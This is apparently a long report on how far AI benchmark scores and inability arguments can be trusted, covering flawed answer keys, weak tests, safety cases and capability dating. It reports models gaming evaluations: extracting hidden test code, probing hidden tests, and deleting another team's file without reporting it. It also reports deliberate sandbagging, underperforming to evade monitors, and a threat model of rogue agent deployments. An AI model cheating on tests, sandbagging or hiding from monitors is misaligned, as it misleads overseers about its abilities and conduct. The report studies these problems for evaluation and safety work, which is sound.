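| System | Right on the 92 sound questions | Matches the key on the 8 faulty ones | Score | Score on sound questions only |
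|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 92 | 0 | 92% | 100% |
| Shares some of the key's mistakes | 89 | 3 | 92% | 97% |
| Has memorised part of the key | 84 | 8 | 92% | 91% |

The first system answered all 100 questions correctly. The third answered only 84 correctly, because every answer that matched a wrong key was itself wrong. A score of 92% is therefore compatible with any true accuracy from 84% to 100%, and it can neither confirm nor rule out that a system is right 99% of the time.

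Scores above 92% are harder to interpret. A system that scores 96% must have matched at least four wrong answers in the key, so it can't be perfect, and the key may have leaked. Published error rates can also understate the relative difference between systems. A fourth system that scores 90% without matching any wrong keys has a published error rate of 10%, not much higher than the first system's 8%, but it made two mistakes on the sound questions while the first system made none.

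Removing the eight faulty questions solves the problem if someone knows which ones they are. With only an estimate that about 8% of the answer keys are wrong, readers have reason to distrust differences between scores near the top, but they can't correct any system's score.

### Tests that are too narrow or too weak

Programming benchmarks use software tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one test required a particular function name that was not in the task description. Another 26 tasks had tests for features the description did not mention. In one, the description covered a single bug, but the tests also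 checked the repairs of two others.

The 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly and the rest were sound, the best possible honest score would be about 84%. The top score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to show progress. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as "almost impossible", which made the company suspect leaks.

OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that rejected good work and unlikely to find tests that accepted bad work. In METR's study, maintainers would have turned down about half of the repairs that passed the tests, which is evidence that tests also accept bad work.

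Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes weak tests in a benchmark of programming-contest problems. On the contest site Codeforces, testers write deliberately flawed solutions, and the problem's authors add test cases until every flawed solution fails. Contestants can also submit inputs that break other people's accepted programs, and the site adds those inputs to its tests. The benchmark's public test set included none of these cases and used different ones, which let some incorrect programs pass.

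To find narrow tests, engineers write several correct solutions that differ from the original and check that all of them pass. They find weak tests by writing wrong solutions and checking that all of them fail.

### Broken environments

A correct repair can also fail because of the computer it runs on. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some tests need an internet connection, and some projects need versions of other software that conflict with those installed. The usual remedy is to run the known correct solution first and drop or fix any task it fails.

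Leaving out those 16 tasks usually has a small effect on scores. GPT-5 Mini's score on one public leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8%. Even for a model that solved every other task and none of these, the difference would be 3.2 points. However, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two companies' scores came from slightly different tests.

An environment can also make a task too easy. The files for a SWE-bench task may include the project's later history, where a model can look up the human-written fix. Epoch AI deletes this history and switches off network access.

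### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system passes a check without doing what the task was meant to require. Some models search for ways to do this. In June 2026, reward hacking prevented METR (2026) from giving a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR defines cheating on its software tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges, in its document on GPT-5.6, that the model cheated on tasks and made up research results.

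The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating runs:

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times, succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats four times. Its success rate is 17% if the cheating runs count as failures and 83% if they count as successes. If the tester leaves out the cheating runs, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two runs.

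Each method makes an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task but found cheating quicker. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved all of those tasks, which is hard to believe. Leaving the runs out assumes that they resembled the honest ones. For Sol, leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the interval reached 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

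METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, is accurate. METR did make a rough judgement from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

The problem had been smaller a few months earlier. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, that GPT-5.4's horizon was 5.7 hours by the standard method and 13 hours with the exploits counted. Counting exploits changed Sol's result by a factor of more than 20.

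METR notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It also warns that if later models seem to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

### Cheating in other tests

Sol is an extreme case, but most models cheat sometimes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In July 2026 it reported on five frontier models in cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor way to check its score.

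*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate results. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, and the honest pass rate was only 26.1%. Some models searched the internet for published solutions. The figures for single models are rough because each model tried each task only once per prompt, but the average for each prompt comes from about 500 attempts.

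Telling the models not to cheat, and warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest prompt, eight models passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more with anti-cheating instructions than without them. Models also searched the web less and probed the test system more. Clearer rules can therefore make a score more trustworthy, but the tester still has to check the runs for cheating.

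Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. A third of the agents cheated at the start, when they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Testers of such teams can't treat the agents' results as independent, and they probably need to remove a detected cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

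### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each version five times.

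Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the models with the lowest rates is uncertain, but chance can't explain the difference between the lowest and highest rates.

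These rates can't be used to correct other scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on a maths test may be sound if that test has no shortcut. A high rate is a reason to read a model's transcripts before believing its score on any test where it could have cheated. A low rate is weaker evidence about other tests, since they may allow ways to cheat that the 25 scenarios lack.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

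Most people who read a benchmark score have no time to check the benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a series of reviews to give them a consistent source of information about benchmark quality, as Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported on eight more benchmarks. Epoch rated one as Verified and three as Flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four. These eight aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of all benchmarks is flawed. Epoch now rates the benchmark SWE-bench Verified as Flawed.

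Bean and colleagues did a much larger review, but they looked instead at whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, which researchers call construct validity. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if its answer key is perfect. For example, the problems in a maths contest that forbids calculators have numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score may not predict how well a model handles awkward ones.

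The team started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then examined them. They found that:

- nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area
- 47.8% of the definitions that papers gave for the ability they tested were contested
- fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks
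- at least 27% chose some of their questions because they were easy to get
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid
- 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Some of these judgements are debatable. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including several of the best known. Still, the low figure for statistics is hard to dispute, and it means that most of these papers gave readers no way to tell whether a difference between models was real or due to luck.

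### What the defences cost

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against leaks. Gray Swan does this with its scenarios, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. If all of FrontierMath had been public, mathematicians around the world could have reported its errors. A developer may also have access to private questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

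Fresh questions can be public, at least for a while. Epoch AI tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, and then on a sequel released in 2026, which the models knew less about. At each game's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. This suggests that it wasn't just relying on what it had read about the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

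*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 maths problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no solution could have leaked before then. Lean checks the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, or about two. Once a proof is public, later models may have learned it, so nobody can repeat the test on that problem under the same conditions.

Reading transcripts catches cheating that the final answer doesn't reveal. A person can't read thousands of long runs, so UK AISI uses a language model to label them and checks the model against cases that people found. The institute treats the rates of cheating it finds as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some. CAISI, a testing centre within NIST, built a similar tool and found both leaked solutions and gamed graders in its own logs. Access also limits who can do these checks. OpenAI let METR read Sol's raw reasoning,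 but under a confidentiality agreement that gave the company the right to review the report. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but other researchers can't repeat the check without the same access.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes an alternative that needs fewer resources, which is to plant shortcuts in the tasks and have software record whether a model takes them. Efroni has released the environments and transcripts, so others can repeat the work. The method can't count cheating that doesn't use the planted shortcuts, and future models may learn to recognise them.

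Manual rescoring can repair almost any of these faults, but it takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's audit required more than 800 reviews for 138 tasks. Rescoring also creates a new version of the test. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI recalculated the scores of only a selection of notable older models, so a model scored on FrontierMath before June 2026 may have no score on the corrected problems.

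## Concluding that a system cannot do a task

Even if a benchmark has no flaws, a low score shows only that a system failed the benchmark's tasks under the test conditions. To conclude that the system cannot do a larger task, such as breaking into a bank's network, evaluators need an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines this as an argument that AI systems cannot cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". Developers can use it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

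### Five premises and how they fail

Suppose a developer wants to show that criminals could not use its new model to do serious damage to well-defended companies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) breaks claims of this kind into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. A full argument needs five premises:

- Serious damage requires a certain task, in this case breaking into the company's network without human help.
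- The test tasks, or proxies, are easier than the real task, so a system that could do the real task would also do well on them.
- The testers used strong elicitation.
- The model failed by a clear margin.
- The margin is wide enough to cover any improvement before the next test.

Serious damage may not require the system to do the task. For example, a criminal could supply a stolen password and have the system do the rest. UK AISI suggests starting from the easiest ways to cause harm, because a system that can't do those very likely can't do harder ones. This approach works only if the testers have identified the easiest way.

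A proxy that is easy for people may not be easy for an AI system. For cyberattacks, the usual proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker proves success by finding hidden text. UK AISI says that expert opinion or baseline experiments can justify the choice of exercises, but a human baseline shows only what people find easy. A model may also fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, as SWE-Lego did when one harness could not read its tool requests.

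Elicitation may be too weak because the model's users will far outnumber its testers and have much more time. Testers can compensate by giving themselves advantages that users won't have, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or extra training on the task.

As models improve, they start to pass the proxies, and the argument no longer works. UK AISI recommends its template only for systems with low enough capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it had chosen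 poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. These are good reasons for doubt, but they are weaker evidence than a clear failure on easier tasks.

A verdict can also go out of date before the next test. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from agents that copy themselves out of human control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had to check whether it was only an incremental improvement. METR found no changes that mattered for these risks in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access.

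### A threshold with a safety margin

Suppose professional security testers who can carry out such break-ins all solve at least 60% of a set of 50 exercises. The developer therefore uses 60% as its proxy threshold. Its model solves 12 of the 50. The table adds an allowance for each source of error, using invented numbers.

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Observed result | 24% |
| Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval | 37% |
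| Plus 10 points for better prompts and tools that outsiders may find | 47% |
| Plus 9 points for three months of progress, at 3 points a month | 56% |
| Threshold | 60% |

The developer can rule out the break-in until the next test, but with only 4 points to spare. If the next test were six months away, the total would be 65% and the argument would fail. It would also fail if outsiders gained 29 points from better elicitation, as Pimpale and colleagues did on SWE-bench Verified.

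A margin of three points a month may also be too small. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of turning recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 39.0%. A margin based on steady progress would not have covered that increase.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

These conclusions matter most in AI developers' safety frameworks, which set duties that apply once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2, for one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological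 safeguards of the previous Fable model.

The thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" may mean something different in September than it did in spring. The version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 also puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card.

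The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, companies should use state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of both weak testing and deliberate underperformance. Testers should at least match the effort that relevant attackers could make, and give the model tools like those it will have once deployed. Companies should also include safety margins for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The code therefore addresses the last three premises of the inability argument fairly directly, although it lets companies decide how large the margins should be. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out its procedures for complying with the code.

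### Ruled out, not ruled out and shown

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that its model was able to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had this ability. It did rule out the ability for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day. As a precaution, Anthropic made Opus 4 harder to steal and added filters against dangerous questions about such weapons.

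OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra went a step further, from "not ruled out" to "shown", in less than a month. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical cybersecurity ability if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

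On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. It acted on preliminary test results and expert assessments, before it had a firmer answer. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the rating two days later.

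The evidence for the stronger verdict was a set of successes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. It therefore built the newer test on which Astra scored 39.0%. That test used 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

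These results show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected systems. OpenAI describes only browsers and operating systems, so whether these count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. The expert assessments also used Astra without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the rating reflects what the model can do, and an ordinary customer would get much less help.

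Some tests can't settle whether a system can do a task. Anthropic ran simulated influence campaigns with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had no safeguards, and the model scored within the range linked to a higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons not to treat the ability as shown, but the test can't help rule it out either.

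### METR's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

No single result would show that a model can automate AI research, whereas one working attack can show that a model can hack a browser. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 using its own tests, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, published at the start of that month, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that follows AI research capabilities, and had ten business days to run its own tests.

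METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The main test evidence was its strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time is easy to measure, so this result is hard to dispute, but it covers only one task. The other main evidence, the questionnaire and the interview, came from the model's developer.

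METR was less sure about full automation of AI research, which it considered unlikely. A fast training run can't settle this question, because researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on. The weaknesses METR had seen in Mythos 5's research judgement support METR's conclusion. So do the weak results on research tasks in Epoch AI's later test of Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. This evidence makes full automation unlikely but doesn't establish an upper limit on what the model can do, so METR was right to express uncertainty.

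Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's verdict also doesn't certify that the model is below a threshold. In its September summary for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used far more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. That estimate is compatible with the September verdict, because people and AI together can work almost twice as fast even if the AI can't do the whole job alone.

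METR has made firmer negative claims when it had broad access to several companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR based its findings about capabilities on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and "noteworthy absences of evidence". A lack of evidence for an ability is informative only if somebody would probably have noticed agents using it. METR expected its conclusion to weaken within months as the agents improved.

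### When a model may be holding back

A model's failure on a test does not show that it cannot do the task if it failed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 read planted documents suggesting that a model too good at chemistry might not be released. It then decided to get some chemistry questions wrong. The situation was artificial, but it showed that a model could sandbag without being directly told to.

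A model that can recognise a test has more opportunity to hold back. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. In 2026, Anthropic also used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for awareness the model did not put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's because the methods differ.

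cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection matters for inability verdicts too, but the audits looked for misbehaviour and did not measure ability. A model might behave better when it suspects a test and still try its hardest at a programming problem. The 43% is therefore no estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 held back on capability tests.

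Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitors, could underperform on purpose without being caught. It found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because testers who argue that a model cannot do a task rely on proxies that are easier than the real task and so may need little reasoning.

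Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. But the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection, so this finding is weaker evidence than it would be for a model less able to hide. In its August report, Anthropic judged that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but listed as a limitation that these abilities might be stronger than it believed.

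Two other checks don't depend on the model's explanations. Testers can train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks and see whether its score suddenly jumps, which may reveal an ability the model was hiding. But this requires correct solutions, and the copy may learn something new from them. Testers can also compare the results with the model's everyday work. In the invented example, a model that could solve 30 of the 50 exercises would have had to fail 18 of them on purpose to score 12. If it routinely solved similar problems for the company's own engineers, that score would look suspicious. This check works less well for rare and dangerous tasks that nobody normally asks the model to do.

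### Who has to prove what

People who agree on the evidence can still reach different conclusions if they put the burden of proof on different sides. One view is that a developer should use its best judgement and treat a model as below a threshold unless the evidence suggests otherwise. It may be impossible to prove that a model cannot do a task if it passes every available proxy test, so strictly requiring proof could trigger every duty for every new model. Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

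Others want the developer to make the case that a system cannot do a task. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, which came days after METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Mowshowitz accepts the decision on CB-2 but asks what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' biological work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic doesn't say in advance what score would cross the threshold, every new model can look like a small step from the last one.

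METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a position between these views. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The case for acting on plausibility is strongest for a threshold like this one, because the warning may come too late if the company waits for proof.

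The proof required should also depend on what the duty costs. Suppose a model with the ability would cause $1 billion of harm, which either a $5 million safeguard or a $500 million pause would prevent. The safeguard is worth having if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.5%, while the pause is worth it only if the chance is above 50%. A verdict of "unlikely" could therefore justify continuing development but not dropping the safeguard.

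The developer also holds most of the evidence, and outsiders can't rebut an argument whose main support is redacted, which is a good reason to expect more from the developer. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an inability argument, developers would have to publish the proxy threshold, the margin and the date of the next test before anyone runs the model.

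## Putting a date on a capability

A safety margin of three months is only useful if everyone agrees when the three months began. A company may have a model for months before releasing it, and testers may publish a result long after they got it. The truth of "AI could do this by September 2026" can therefore depend on which of these dates the speaker means.

### Five dates for one model

METR dates its observations about an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and METR published its summary the same day. The table separates the dates one could attach to a claim about this model.

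| Kind of date | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The model existed inside the company | 23 September 2026 at the latest | Governments, and anyone worried about misuse within the company |
| Outsiders tested it | By 23 September | Anyone deciding what the result is evidence of |
| The company released it | 9 November | Customers |
| The testers published the result | 9 November | Readers working out how old the news is |
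| Someone found how to get a given result | Different for each task | Anyone who relies on an old failure |

For almost seven weeks, METR knew of a model that it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but only Anthropic's staff, not the public, could use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped its engineers before release with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anyone who judged AI in October by the public models alone would have dated these abilities too late.

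A release date also depends on who gets the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2. If those safeguards block an ability, approved organisations got it in November and the general public did not.

The test date is for the version METR tested. Applying METR's observations to the November release assumes that Anthropic's later work changed nothing important. That assumption is fairly safe for a task the early version could do, but less safe for one it failed, because later training may have added the ability.

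A verdict can also come long after the situation it describes. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold "at the time". METR based this claim about July on what it had learned by November, and readers need both dates to see that nobody outside the company could have relied on it in the summer.

### How a later technique moves a date back

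In early 2022, testers usually tested a language model on maths by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new one. That January, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models did much better if the examples also included the working, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing out the steps lets it use earlier results in later ones. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Google's PaLM model scored 18% with the ordinary prompt and 57% with chain-of-thought prompting.

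In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without any examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. With this change, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling solved 79% of a set of simple word problems, up from 18%.

The model did not change between the two tests. A tester who reported 18% in April would have measured correctly, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not solve most of these problems. The model had the ability from the start, and people learned how to use it in May. Customers care more about the date people learned to use an ability, since it doesn't help them before then. A company deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download should care more about when the model first had the ability, because it can't take the model back when somebody finds a better prompt.

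The first known success therefore gives only the latest possible date for an ability. To find an earlier date, testers have to run the new technique on older models, which is possible only if somebody still has them. The version of GPT-3 that scored 79% had received extra training and was much newer than the original from June 2020, so its score is weak evidence about the original. Wei and colleagues found that the technique did little for small models, which tended to write fluent but wrong steps.

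Extra training changes the model, so it doesn't move the date back in the same way. If someone trains a model from 2023 on solutions from 2026 and it then passes a test, the trained model has had the ability only since 2026. An elaborate harness is a borderline case, but if it counts as part of the system, the system dates from when its newest part was made.

The reasoning setting on newer models can make a similar difference. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on a set of competition maths problems without extended reasoning and 58% with a large allowance for it. A dated score is hard to interpret if the tester doesn't report this setting.

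### Comparing models from different years

To compare models from different years, testers need a scale that covers all of them. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks together with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

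expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for its time horizons. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

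Two models can get comparable scores without ever taking the same test. In Epoch's maths data, Meta's LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, has a score only on GSM8K. GPT-5, from August 2025, has scores only on harder tests. GPT-4 links them, because it has scores on both GSM8K and a set of mock exams for the AIME, an American maths competition:

| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 54% | – |
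| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | – | 87% |

Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α. When two models take the same benchmark, D cancels out and only the difference in ability is left. Other models' scores in the same data suggest slopes of roughly 0.15 for GSM8K and 0.25 for the mock exams, so:

- GPT-4 is ahead of LLaMA-65B by (2.44 − 0.16)/0.15, or about 15 points.
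- GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 by (1.90 + 4.60)/0.25, or 26 points.
- GPT-5 is therefore ahead of LLaMA-65B by about 41 points.

The difference is 38 points in Epoch AI's full calculation. The rough version relies heavily on GPT-4's score of 1%. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the gap between it and GPT-5 would be almost 3 points smaller. Scores near 0% or 100% contain little information, so the real index uses many models as links, and Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks.

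The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, late-2026 models scored as follows:

| Model | ECI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 11 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 11 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | Mantell and Stewart, 23 October |
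| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | Mantell and Stewart, 23 October |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | Lee |

An ECI score needs its own date, because each new result can change the whole fit. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Fable 5.1 had 164 when Astra first took the lead. By Mantell and Stewart's October issue, Fable 5.1 had 166, although Fable 5.1 itself had not changed.

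*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and lets Epoch calculate how likely one model is to be better than another. In the November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

A single number also hides differences between fields. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's separate index for maths, but its 164 on the index for software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. The overall index also can't show whether a model is good enough for a job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led it when Hong tested models on Epoch's own work, but both fell short of the employee standard.

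### Lewis's objection to the units

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units that work this way. A pupil who gets 80 questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 40, but not necessarily twice as good. Scores could be converted into amounts of ability only if they almost perfectly tracked what the test measures, and if what the test measures were almost the same as the ability people care about.

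The ECI's S-shaped curve determines how much ability each gain in score represents. On any one benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% counts half as much as a rise from 50% to 88%. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores equally well and would give different distances between models.

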